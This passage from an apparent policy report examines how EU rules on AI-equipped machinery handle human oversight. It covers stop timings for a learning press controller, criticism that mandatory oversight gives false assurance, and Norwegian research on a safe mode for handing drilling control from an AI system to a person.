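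One rule lets the supervisor stop, start or move the machine only while they can see its working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, the rule would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a cautious supervisor would want to stop the machine. A sensible design would stop it automatically if the camera feed were lost.

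### What changed in July 2026

Under the original plan, makers of AI-equipped machinery would have had to follow both laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this and also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start since the Omnibus |
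|---|---|---|
| AI in listed uses, such as electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
| The rest of the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |

The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but Article 14 no longer applies to them directly. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, describes this as a shift to sector-specific rules. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block its text. For about 18 months from January 2027, machines that learn may therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, which are already fairly strict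 about limits and stops.

The Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include the deployer's duty to choose overseers with enough training and authority. For machinery, that omission would leave a gap in the area where operators at Toledo and ENEOS hesitated. National workplace safety laws may fill the gap, but they differ by country.

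The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The change therefore mainly helps suppliers whose systems posed no such danger.

For AI systems that remain directly under the Act, the Omnibus allows a company that sold even one unit of a model before the start date to keep selling that model under the old rules until the design changes significantly. Plants could therefore install new units of an old controller for years after 2027.

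### A press that moves faster than a person

A worker might load each piece of cold sheet metal into a press by hand while a learning controller sets the speed of the ram to save time. If the ram travels 40 centimetres at half a metre a second, it closes in 0.8 seconds. A worker who needs 1 second to react and 1 second to reach the emergency stop would touch the button 1.2 seconds after the press had closed.

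The Machinery Regulation deals with this danger without relying on the worker's reactions. The press needs a guard that prevents it from starting while the guard is open, or a device such as a light curtain that stops the ram before a hand can reach it. If a worker could open the guard and reach the ram before it stopped, the guard must stay locked until the danger has passed.

Learning could undermine this protection. Suppose the ram takes 0.2 seconds to stop from 0.5 metres a second, and engineers have placed the light curtain at the right distance for that stopping time. If the controller learns to run the ram at 0.7 metres a second, stopping it with the same braking force takes 0.28 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres a second travels another 16 centimetres in the extra 0.08 seconds, and could reach the ram while it is still moving. The regulation forbids such a change, so the manufacturer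 needs a speed limit that the controller cannot alter.

Whether the AI is high-risk depends on what it does. If it determines when the worker's hands are clear, it performs a safety function. If it only chooses the speed, and separate devices limit the speed and stop the ram whatever the AI does, it is arguably not a safety component. The table assumes that the AI is high-risk and that the Commission carries over Article 14 unchanged.

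| Issue | Machinery Regulation's existing rules | Requirements from Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the press | Emergency stop, as a backup to guards | Stop button or similar procedure, ending in a safe state |
| Understanding the controller | Explains its planned actions where relevant | Overseer understands its limits and can interpret its output |
| Changes through learning | No hazardous changes to settings | Overseer can detect unexpected performance |
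| Trusting the controller too much | Not addressed directly | Overseer remains aware of the tendency |
| Whether a person can act within 0.8 seconds | No test specified | No test specified |

Even if a manufacturer provided a clear display, a training course and a red stop button, the worker would still be 1.2 seconds late. A strict assessor might decide that this is not effective oversight, but could cite no figure in the law to support that decision. Under the time test from the first section, the stop button cannot count as protection against a single stroke.

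Human oversight could still help with slower problems. If the controller gradually raised the speed over a week and more parts began to crack, the worker would have time to notice and switch to a fixed speed. A useful legal test would therefore apply to each hazard separately.

### Does mandatory oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies often require people to oversee algorithms without evidence that they can do so. The requirement can then make a faulty system seem acceptable. Salgado-Criado cites this work and a warning by Green and Amba Kak that human supervision can create a false sense of security. Salgado-Criado also cites Ben Wagner's criticism that an overseer can become a scapegoat for the company.

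Green's evidence comes largely from officials who receive computer advice about individual people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Stopping a machine is a different task, but the Toledo refinery shows that the criticism applies to industry too. The refinery counted its operators' responses as protection but had not equipped them to respond.

Defenders of the European rules can reply that the law does not rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 of the AI Act is one of several requirements, and the Machinery Regulation forbids manufacturers to substitute an emergency stop for other protection. A company could not legally leave the guard off a press on the grounds that a worker is watching it. This defence is good for machinery, where guards and interlocks are well understood, but weaker for a learning controller in a chemical plant, which might fail in ways nobody foresaw.

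Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. An operator accused of reacting too late could point to a design that left too little time, but only if someone had measured the time available. Salgado-Criado questions whether a person has to be directly responsible for AI decisions. When a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company can be liable even though nobody was controlling it.

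Salgado-Criado would give oversight to people or machines, whichever does it better, and favours automating responses when time is critical. In support, Salgado-Criado cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, saying that operators' errors and misreadings often caused them. Fukushima is a poor example, because a tsunami had knocked out the plant's power. The argument also risks the scapegoating that Wagner criticised, since it leaves out the instruments and training those operators had.

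Removing people altogether would often remove the only protection against a fault that no designer anticipated. Green proposes a more moderate remedy, that an organisation should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. This is easier to show for machinery than for court decisions, because a company can time its operators in unannounced drills and compare their response times with how quickly the hazard develops. Britain's guidance on fuel tanks already limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm, and Europe's AI standards could set a similar limit for human oversight.

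European product law is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, but many oversight failures arise later, in the plant. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and other partners published guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. It recommends keeping people involved in important decisions, designing systems to fail safely and guarding against the loss of manual skills. The guidance is voluntary, so it has less force than the European laws, but it addresses working practices and staffing, which a product's certificate cannot guarantee.

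### From a legal duty to a drilling rig

Norwegian work on automated drilling shows what engineers would have to build to make oversight possible. In 2026, Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, published an account of a study by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the research institute NORCE. Drilling is a hard case because conditions in a well can change quickly and sensors cannot measure everything directly. The Machinery Regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery on board, so it does not cover equipment on a floating rig.

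The researchers examined three imagined incidents. In the first, an autonomous system makes drilling decisions from uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough to intervene in time. In the second, AI manages the pressure in the well while a person supervises, but the display does not show the basis for the AI's decisions. In the third, a language model produces a drilling plan with errors, and its users do not understand the model's limitations.

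A buyer could specify and test a requirement based on each incident. The system should show the driller how uncertain its data are and what it is about to do, and show the supervisor its limitations. Both displays have to be selective, because too much information would make the situation harder to follow. Software should detect and report when two suppliers' systems assess the same well differently.

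The most concrete proposal is Safe Mode Management, a method for moving from autonomous to manual control. When something unexpected happens, the system switches to a temporary safe state while the driller works out what is going on, rather than shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the driller at once. On a rig, this might mean pausing the drilling while the pumps keep the pressure in the well steady.

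This turns the "safe state" of Article 14 into a requirement that engineers can measure. Suppose a well would become dangerous 3 minutes after the AI lost a reliable pressure reading, and the driller needs 8 minutes to take over. Without a safe mode, the driller would be 5 minutes late. Under Bridges's rule of allowing twice the response time, the driller should have 16 minutes, so the safe mode would have to hold the well steady for at least 13. It would also need a source of pressure data other than the failed sensor.

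Havtil's account does not include such times, and the three incidents are thought experiments rather than trials with drillers. Researchers could collect the missing evidence by timing crews in a simulator, with and without the safe mode, when the crews do not know when the AI will fail.
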